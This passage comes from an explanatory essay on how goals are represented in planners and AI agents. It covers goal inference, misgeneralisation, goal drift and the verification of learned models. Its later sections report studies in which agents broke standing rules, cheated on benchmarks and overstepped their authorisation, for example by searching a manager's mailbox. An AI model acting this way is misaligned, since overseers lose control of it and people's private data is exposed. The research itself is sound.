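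weight of a goal = 2^(−length in bits) / (share of random behaviours that do at least as well)

Suppose the operator fills a kettle, boils the water and makes tea. The goal "have tea" might take 5 bits to describe, and 1 random behaviour in 1,024 might achieve it as well as the operator did, which gives it a weight of 1,024/2^5 = 32. "Touch the kettle" might take only 3 bits, but 1 random behaviour in 16 would achieve it, so its weight is 16/2^3 = 2. A goal that listed every movement the operator made might take 40 bits. Even if only 1 random behaviour in a million did as well, its weight would be about a millionth. The program would therefore give most of the probability to "have tea", and the search would plan for that goal.

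Nobody knows how to do this in a large neural network. The essay tries the calculation only on a very small example, and it gives the main difficulty as identifying a person, or any other agent, among the network's computations. The method could mistake a chess program or even a thermometer for the operator. The world model's ontology might also be so different from a human one that the goal with the shortest description in it would seem strange to us. By the end of the project, one of the researchers thought that systems with this structure were unlikely to reach human-level intelligence, because the most capable search would itself be learned.

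*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, from 2023, is more optimistic and argues that people need to understand only an AI's world model. They could discard the rest of the AI and either train a new policy on the model or write a search over it by hand, with a concept from the model as the target. This would combine the accuracy of a learned model with a goal that people had chosen and understood. The probes used on LeWorldModel are a modest start, since they can find a block's position in a latent state. But a probe needs labelled examples, and these are much harder to produce for a concept like "what this person values".

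### The pointers problem

All these methods assume that the thing a person wants has a counterpart in the machine's model. Wentworth questioned this in an earlier essay, *The Pointers Problem*. He observes that people mostly care about things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, and seldom about the light that reaches their eyes. In statistics, such inferred things are called latent variables in a person's model of the world. A human goal is therefore a function of variables in a human model, and another model may have nothing that corresponds to them.

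His example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy and would not be satisfied with a false belief that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do to help. The same difficulty can affect more ordinary goals whenever a person's model is wrong or vague. An AI that adopts the person's model will share its mistakes, but the person's goal may be undefined in a better model. De Blanc's map between two ontologies is one attempt to translate goals from one model to another, but it needs both models written out in full, and nobody has a person's model in that form.

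Asking people what they prefer doesn't solve the problem either. If an AI learns from how people rank pictures of possible outcomes, people will overlook any harm the pictures don't show. The AI may then learn that people dislike seeing harm, and so favor outcomes that hide it. People could rank the AI's actions instead, but they would have to predict the results, and some actions may not fit into their model of the world. Wentworth gives the example of genetic engineering for someone in premodern times.

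A person who gives a robot the goal Clean(cup) wants a cup without harmful bacteria, but has never seen any bacteria. If people label the recordings for action-model learning by eye, the network will learn to detect cups that look clean. LatPlan may have no symbol for cleanness, since it only has to reconstruct pictures. A language model can write sensible rules about washing, but whether a cup counts as clean will depend on a detector. Someone who searches a neural network for the concept may find a variable that tracks shininess. In each case the goal would contain the right word, but the robot could still treat a cup with harmful bacteria as clean.

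### Do good models of the world share concepts?

Wentworth thinks at least some human concepts, such as "tree", refer to things that other models would also represent. Even an alien with a very different view of the world could notice that trees all over the Earth are similar, and that studying one helps to predict the others. The natural abstraction hypothesis generalises this, holding that the world itself makes some concepts useful, so models that predict well will tend to converge on the same ones, including many that people use.

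Researchers have tried to make the idea precise by proposing that a good high-level concept should capture the information that the many small parts of a system share, so that once someone knows the concept, observing one part reveals little more about the others. For example, if someone knows that a tree is an oak, looking at one leaf does little to help them predict the shape of a leaf on the far side. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues on engineering grounds that many components of an advanced AI would have to use its world model, so the model would need to store concepts in a consistent format, which people might learn to read.

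*Research Agenda*, a 2025 plan for building a readable world model, relies on the same hypothesis but avoids decoding a neural network. It proposes to compress a large, varied body of data into the shortest possible description in a language people understand, such as Python. The shortest description should define each shared pattern once and build complicated concepts out of simpler ones. If it needed an unfamiliar ontology, it would have to define that ontology in steps that people could follow. Including an opaque neural network would make the description much longer, because it would have to list every parameter. The plan's author hopes to finish in three to five years but has hardly begun work on how to divide raw data into comparable examples, one of the three main subproblems.

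Some evidence supports convergence, such as the grid of positions and speeds that de Vries and colleagues recognised in MuZero's latent states. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models by checking whether they treated the same items as similar. More capable language models agreed more closely with the vision models. But the agreement reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the team left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

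There is also evidence against shared concepts. LeWorldModel left out small objects that people would consider the point of the task. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* discusses experiments that edited facts stored in a language model. After researchers changed the stored location of the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote about the tower as if it stood there, but did not mention it when the conversation was about Rome. Similarly, an edit to a fact about cheese did not carry over to particular kinds of cheese. The essay suggests that those models may not have been capable enough to need a unified world model, or that researchers had not found it. The experiments used much weaker language models than those of 2026, so they are not strong evidence about current ones.

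The evidence that models and people share concepts is stronger for positions and common objects than for cleanliness or happiness. Rough agreement is also not enough for planning. A model's concept of a clean cup could match the human one in nearly every photograph but differ in a few odd cases, and a planner searching for high-scoring outcomes could find those cases.

### Clear goals and mistaken expectations

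A goal can fail to express what a person wants even if the person and the robot agree on the meaning of every word in it. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) studies this problem in ordinary symbolic planning, where goals are lists of facts. For example, someone asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The robot finds the shortest plan, which uses poor tea leaves from the bottom of the cupboard. The person wanted good leaves but forgot to say so, or never considered that the robot might use the poor ones.

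They call a stated goal misaligned if the robot has a plan that achieves it without achieving everything the person wanted. Whether a goal is misaligned therefore depends on what the robot can do. "Make tea" would be a fine goal in a kitchen that contained only good leaves. People leave out conditions that seem inevitable given their picture of the robot and its surroundings. A general question like "Is that all you want?" is unlikely to help, because nobody would think to answer that the tea should contain water.

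The proposed solution uses a plan that the person suggests. Suppose the person tells the robot to fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good leaves from the top shelf and make tea, not knowing that the robot can't climb ladders. The robot can still work out what the person expected by simulating the plan in a model of the person's beliefs. The expected result includes tea, good leaves and a ladder that the robot has used. The full goal must include what the person asked for and can't include anything outside this expected result. If the robot could achieve the whole expected result another way, it could do so without asking. Here it can't, so it has to find out whether the ladder matters.

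To choose its questions, the robot considers how well each fact would explain the length of the person's plan. It gives a fact the weight

e^(−|length of the person's plan − length of the shortest plan that includes the fact|)

with both lengths measured in the model of the person's beliefs. Suppose the person's plan has seven steps. The shortest plan for tea with good leaves also has seven, so good leaves get a weight of 1. The shortest plan that makes tea and leaves the kettle on the counter has four, so the kettle's position gets a weight of e^(−3), or about 0.05, and is probably a side effect. The robot combines such weights with what it knows about which facts it can achieve, and asks the most useful questions first. In the tea example, it needed 4.2 questions on average.

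Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on 25 standard planning problems with simulated people. They removed one fact from each goal and made each person's beliefs about the actions partly wrong. In 13 problems the robot needed no questions, because it could achieve everything the person expected. In the hardest problem it asked about 29 questions, instead of the 55 needed to ask about every fact. The reduction was small in the blocks world, where there were few facts to ask about. The robot also knew exactly what the person believed and always got a correct answer, advantages it would often lack in a real kitchen.

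In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues drop the assumption that the robot knows the person's exact beliefs and let it consider a range of possibilities. For example, a tourist asks for a route to a museum and expects to see the city centre on the way, because every route they know passes through it. They don't know about the metro, which bypasses the centre. For each set of beliefs the tourist might have, the robot looks for places the tourist would consider unavoidable, tries to include them in the route, and asks the tourist about any it can't include.

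In a study with 54 people, 68.5 percent preferred a robot that asked one well-chosen question to one that asked about everything, which meant 22 questions in the tourist version. But when participants answered questions about the tasks, they chose the best way for the robot to act only 68 percent of the time, and nearly everyone got a question about loading coffee beans wrong. Tulli and colleagues take these errors as a sign that people's expectations differ from what is best for the robot. The errors are also a reason for caution about the method, which assumes that people answer the robot's questions correctly.

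### Checking a learned model against a written specification

Some researchers want a computer to check a learned model against a written statement of what the system must do. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", a framework that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) sets out a research plan for agents that do such checks while they learn.

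Delgrange's example is a warehouse robot that must eventually deliver a package and always avoid collisions. Engineers write this requirement in temporal logic, a formal language with terms for "always" and "eventually", and a program converts it into a reward for training. As the robot learns to act, it learns a simplified world model that a verifier can analyse. The verifier then certifies how well the robot's behaviour meets the requirement in the model and how closely the model matches the real environment.

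A safety proof about a learned model tells us about the real world only if the model's error is also bounded. Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of a collision within 100 steps is at most 1 percent in the model. If the model's probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most 0.0001 at each step, the errors can add up to at most 100 × 0.0001 = 1 percent, so the real chance of a collision is at most 2 percent. If they could be wrong by 0.01 at each step, the limit would be 101 percent, which guarantees nothing.

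The limit on the error must also hold wherever the robot goes. Delgrange describes a robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never met the forklifts that use it. A good verifier would mark that route as uncertified until the robot had collected more data. Existing estimates of a model's error tend to be overcautious. They also often assume that the robot's data already cover the places it will visit, which stops being true as its behaviour changes. Delgrange hopes for certificates that update as the robot learns.

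Delgrange also suggests that when something unexpected happens, such as a blocked corridor, a language model could revise the specification and write a new world model as a program. A verifier would then check the program and report any errors. He warns that the programs may be inconsistent, that repeated checking may be slow, and that errors may grow if the specification or the model drifts. People also need to read any specification that a language model rewrites, because a verifier can prove that a robot meets a requirement even if it isn't what people wanted.

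A certificate of this kind gives people a readable goal and a measure of how far to trust the predictions about it. But it doesn't establish that the robot's sensors detect what people mean by the words in the goal. If the robot brushes against a worker kneeling behind a crate and its detector doesn't count this as a collision, the robot could do it every day without breaking the certified rule.

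## Does the goal slot hold everything the system pursues?

A robot's goal is incomplete if the robot also pursues things that are not in its goal slot, which can happen even when it detects every collision correctly. Shakey's goals were incomplete too, but people could read its code to find what else steered it. In a learned planner, similar preferences can be stored in trained weights.

### Where else a preference can sit

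In planners that aim at a goal image, the goal slot comes fairly close to holding everything the system pursues. The encoder influences which features count, but DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel contain no part that learned to prefer one outcome to another. Without such a part, their plans are short. Designers who want longer plans usually add trained parts, such as the critic in LeCun's design, which estimates the cost beyond the planner's horizon.

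A critic trained on an old goal can override a new one. For example, a robot is on square 5 of a nine-square corridor, and its planner looks two moves ahead. The written cost is 1 for each move until the robot reaches its goal, and the critic estimates how many moves will remain after those two. Engineers trained the critic when the goal was square 9, and they now change the goal to square 1 without retraining the critic.

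| Plan | Written cost | Old critic's estimate | Total | Total with a retrained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves left, to square 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Two moves right, to square 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Neither end of the corridor is within two moves, so both plans have the same written cost and the critic's estimate determines the choice. The robot walks to the old goal. From square 3, it would have gone to the new goal, because two moves left would have finished the task at a total cost of 2, while two moves right would have cost 2 + 4 = 6. An engineer who tested the edit only from squares near the new goal would therefore conclude that it had worked.

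A critic that takes the goal as an input can avoid this fault. The reachability network that Li and colleagues added to their planner is one such critic, because it compares any two latent states. It still needs training on enough different goals to be accurate about a new one.

A policy that only proposes candidate actions, and doesn't score them, can still keep a system from achieving its goal. If it gives the right sequence of actions a probability of 1 in 1,000, a search over 100 candidates has about a 10 percent chance of including that sequence, however well the cost function would have rated it. MuZero relies heavily on such a policy, as He and colleagues found when they removed it.

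Modules that set subgoals have even more freedom. In LeCun's example of a trip from New York to Paris, the part of the system that looks for a taxi works towards reaching the airport and doesn't directly use the goal of reaching Paris. If the module above it had learned from travellers who always stopped to shop, it might add a stop at a shop to the subgoals, and the cost function would register only a short delay.

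### Would each module keep to its job?

Despite these extra parts, some people expect LeCun's design to be easier to understand than most alternatives. The online essay *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* argues that explicit planning gives a causal reason for each action, because the agent chooses actions that its model predicts will lead to low-cost states. People who could decode the predicted states could check a plan and stop it if it contained a catastrophe. With a policy network, they would have to infer the agent's goal from the network's internal activity.

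The essay's claim holds only if the separation between the world model and the actor (the part that chooses actions) survives training. LeCun assumes this but does not defend it. His design lets signals from the cost function flow back into the world model, and the configurator has to learn to adjust all the other modules. If engineers train the parts together, the world model or the configurator could learn policies of its own.

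A small calculation shows how a predictor could acquire a preference. Suppose engineers train it partly to be accurate and partly to make low costs achievable. For a plan with a true cost of 4, let *p* be the predicted cost, and let training minimise

w(p − 4)² + 0.5p

where *w* is larger for plans that the robot has often tried. The minimum is at p = 4 − 0.25/w. For a familiar plan with w = 1, the prediction is 3.75, which is nearly right. For a rarely tried plan with w = 0.1, it is 1.5. The planner would now favour unfamiliar plans, although nobody had put novelty in the goal slot.

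Some participants in the discussion had the stronger worry that a module might develop its own search, aimed at an objective nobody had chosen. Alignment researchers call this a mesa-optimiser. One commenter replied that the system already has a planner, so training is unlikely to produce another. A second commenter answered that every module has a task and may do it best by optimising something. A third was moderately optimistic that a world model could remain just a world model, because engineers can tailor its structure narrowly to prediction. The risk probably differs between modules. A hidden search seems to be of little use for predicting the next latent state, but choosing good subgoals for a long task is itself a planning problem.

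There is little evidence of such hidden searches in planners like these. The predictors in DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC learned without any goal signal, and no experiment appears to have found a separate optimiser inside one. The nearest evidence is from other kinds of agents. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) cites studies suggesting that some model-free agents learn to plan without a built-in planner. There is better evidence for the weaker claim that modules trained on one reward can come to favour different things.

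### The coin and the wall

That evidence comes from early experiments on goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

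The agent had an actor, which chose its moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and helped to train the actor. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images with and without a coin. The coin made no noticeable difference to its estimates, which were much higher at the end of the level and highest when the agent was touching the final wall. The team then made that wall permeable. An actor that pursued what the critic rated highest would have stopped there, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. Training with a single reward for collecting coins thus produced a critic that gave high estimates at walls and an actor that moved right.

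These agents were model-free, so the result bears only indirectly on planners. A planner with a written cost for missing the coin would not have to infer its goal from past rewards, but its critic still would. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if the learned estimate of reward is biased, a better world model could make matters worse by helping the agent reach the wrong outcome more competently.

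More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level later found coins anywhere in it.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why ordinary training can miss the fault. Suppose a mouse is meant to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99 percent of the training mazes. A mouse that always runs to that corner gets about 99 percent of the best possible average reward, so training that stops within 1 percent of the optimum could produce this behavior.

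Their alternative adds an adversary, which repeatedly chooses mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. It would concentrate on mazes with the cheese elsewhere, and the mouse would do badly until it learned to look for cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close to optimal by this standard cannot misgeneralise in the mazes the adversary can choose from. In their experiments, existing methods of this type were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes failed. The proof also assumes that the reward is correct in the unusual mazes, which is harder to guarantee for a household robot than for a mouse in a grid.

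### A goal as input, without a planner

Some policies take a goal as an input whenever they act, so people can change the goal without retraining. One example is Octo, which Assran and colleagues compared with V-JEPA 2-AC. Octo's goal image affects its actions through the same weights that hold every habit the network learned from its training recordings.

A sufficiently capable policy of this kind must nevertheless contain a world model, according to a theorem by Richens and colleagues. They assume that the agent observes everything relevant about an environment with a finite number of states, that it can get from any state to any other, that there are at least two actions, and that the probabilities of what each action does never change. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this type, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times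 as often as the best possible agent. Anyone who can observe what it does when given different goals can then work out the probability P that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for an agent that can handle 11 subgoals and 0.07 for one that can handle 101.

The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible ways to succeed and observe which it picks. Suppose someone wants to know how often a robot's push opens a stiff door. They tell the robot to turn left if it will try to get at most 30 successes in 100 pushes, and to turn right if it will try to get more than 30. A competent robot chooses the turn that matches the more likely result. If it keeps turning right as they raise the threshold and switches to left at about 70, the push works roughly 70 percent of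 the time.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of this on simulated agents in a world with 20 states and 5 actions. They recovered the model accurately on average, even though each agent failed completely at some goals. They also proved that an agent whose goals all concern the next step does not need a model. Nayebi (2026), in *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, gives the example of a thermostat, which only has to compare the temperature with a set point. He extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, act partly at random and do well on average rather than on every goal. In that setting, researchers can't always recover the environment's hidden rules, but they can show that the agent must keep the information it needs to tell which results are more likely.

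Planning derives behaviour from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives an agent's goal from its behaviour and a model. Richens and colleagues derive the model from behaviour and goals, so their procedure can't reveal a goal that the investigator has not already supplied.

An agent can also satisfy the theorem's conditions while pursuing something besides its assigned goals. Two robots might achieve every assigned goal equally often, even though one always passes a charger on the way. The procedure would recover the same doors and corridors from both, to within its error, and would not reveal that one robot prefers to pass chargers. Someone could then apply inverse reinforcement learning using the recovered model, but Richens and colleagues note that this fully determines a reward only if the agent's best behaviour is known in several environments.

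### When the goal slot is a text prompt

Language-model agents, programs in which a language model repeatedly uses tools to carry out a task, merge the parts most fully. A person types the goal into the prompt, and a single network does any predicting and choosing. The prompt is easy to read and edit, but the network also takes in its own earlier actions, the files it has opened and any messages it receives, and it has preferences from training.

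The standard test of whether such agents keep to their goals comes from *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025). An agent manages a simulated investment fund, and its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start) tells it either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. It then receives news articles and emails that argue for the opposite goal but don't order it to change. The score is the drop in the share of the budget invested in stocks that fit the assigned goal, compared with a run without this pressure. A drop from 80 to 60 percent gives a score of 0.2.

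With profit as the goal and a plain prompt, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93. A more emphatic prompt lowered the scores considerably. Drift was stronger when the agent had to switch back after the prompt had told it to pursue the other goal temporarily. Arike and colleagues suspected that the models were imitating their own earlier behaviour. Filling the same stretch of text with a repeated word caused much less drift, so distance from the prompt did not seem to be the main reason. However, most of the correlations supporting the imitation explanation were not statistically significant.

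*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models released in 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under pressure, these models kept to the profit goal almost perfectly for 30 steps. But several continued to buy the wrong stocks when they took over from an older model, GPT-4o mini, that had drifted for 30 steps. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the stated goal.

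The same team also tested editing the goal slot by rewriting the system prompt after 15 steps to replace profit with low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did too when it could reason before acting. Without that reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, as did Qwen3-235B. Their past choices affected their behavior more than the new prompt did, much as the old critic had more effect than the new goal in the corridor.

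More recent models do very well when nobody pushes them towards another goal. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build browser games from written specifications. A typical build took several hours and hundreds of model calls, often more than a thousand, and the system repeatedly replaced the agent's history with a shorter version along the way. A language model then reviewed samples of the agents' operations and judged whether each still served the task and whether it followed the agent's original plan.

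| Model | Operations that served the task | The same, leaving aside rules about how to work | Operations that followed the plan, last quarter of large builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.7% | 99.9% | 91.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 96.1% | 99.3% | 98.6% |

Most of GPT-6.1 Sol's departures from its plan still served the game, typically because the agent had taken on approved work after writing the plan. On large builds, Kimi K3's lapses were most common in the first quarter, so they do not look like gradual forgetting. The few real violations were of instructions about how to work, such as when an agent started writing code after being asked only to plan. The figures measure whether agents kept working on the right thing, not whether they succeeded. The best tested system earned under two-thirds of the points for working features.

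### How rules disappear

Aggregate scores can combine failures that have different causes. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes between cases where the goal is missing from the text the model reads later and cases where the goal is still there but the model no longer connects it to the right object. The second kind of failure resembles Shakey pushing the wrong box to the door while the goal formula stayed unchanged.

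Part of a goal can be lost when an agent's history is summarised. When the history becomes too long for the model to read, the software usually asks the model to summarise it and continues from the summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, using tasks in which an agent had to rebuild a program from a working copy and its documentation. The instructions contained three rules against cheating: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

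The agents could usually recover the goal from the files they were writing, but the rules existed only in the conversation, so an agent can keep its goal through a long task but lose the limits on it. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries lost 6 percent of the requirements about what to build, 36 percent of the instructions about how to work and 37 percent of those about what to leave alone. These losses do not explain why agents began to cheat, because the cheating they observed started before the first summary.

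Engineers could prevent this loss by putting the rules in the system prompt, which the software supplies again after each summary. But an agent can also stop following a rule that is still in the prompt. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a standing rule that favoured one value over another. In one experiment, the rule told the agent to reuse an earlier login check for speed, while comments in the code argued for checking again for security. GPT-5 mini broke the rule increasingly often, and by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, the model showed no comparable drift.

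Many people would prefer GPT-5 mini's choice, but that choice came from preferences the model acquired in training, not from the goal slot. Those preferences vary between models. Grok Code Fast 1, for instance, gave way to comments arguing against protecting users' privacy. Saebo and colleagues warn that an attacker who can edit the code could exploit such preferences by inventing a security problem that persuades an agent to ignore a legitimate instruction. They tested three fairly small models from 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

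Agents can also overstep without any such pressure. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks that agents could complete within their authority, each with a tempting shortcut that exceeded it. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might have all the contact details it needs but also be able to search a manager's mailbox. Models that completed at least 90 percent of the tasks, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, crossed a boundary in 43 to 61 percent of runs. Less capable models overstepped less often but finished fewer tasks.

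Every task contained a temptation, so these rates do not show how often agents overstep in ordinary use. The shortcuts were rarely necessary, since at least one run succeeded without crossing a boundary in 86 percent of the tasks. Some of the boundaries were professional customs that the prompt did not state. A person who asks an assistant for an email seldom thinks to add that it should stay out of the manager's mailbox, so the prompt did not fully state what the person wanted. It also did not fully describe what steered the agent, which looked for private information that the task did not require.
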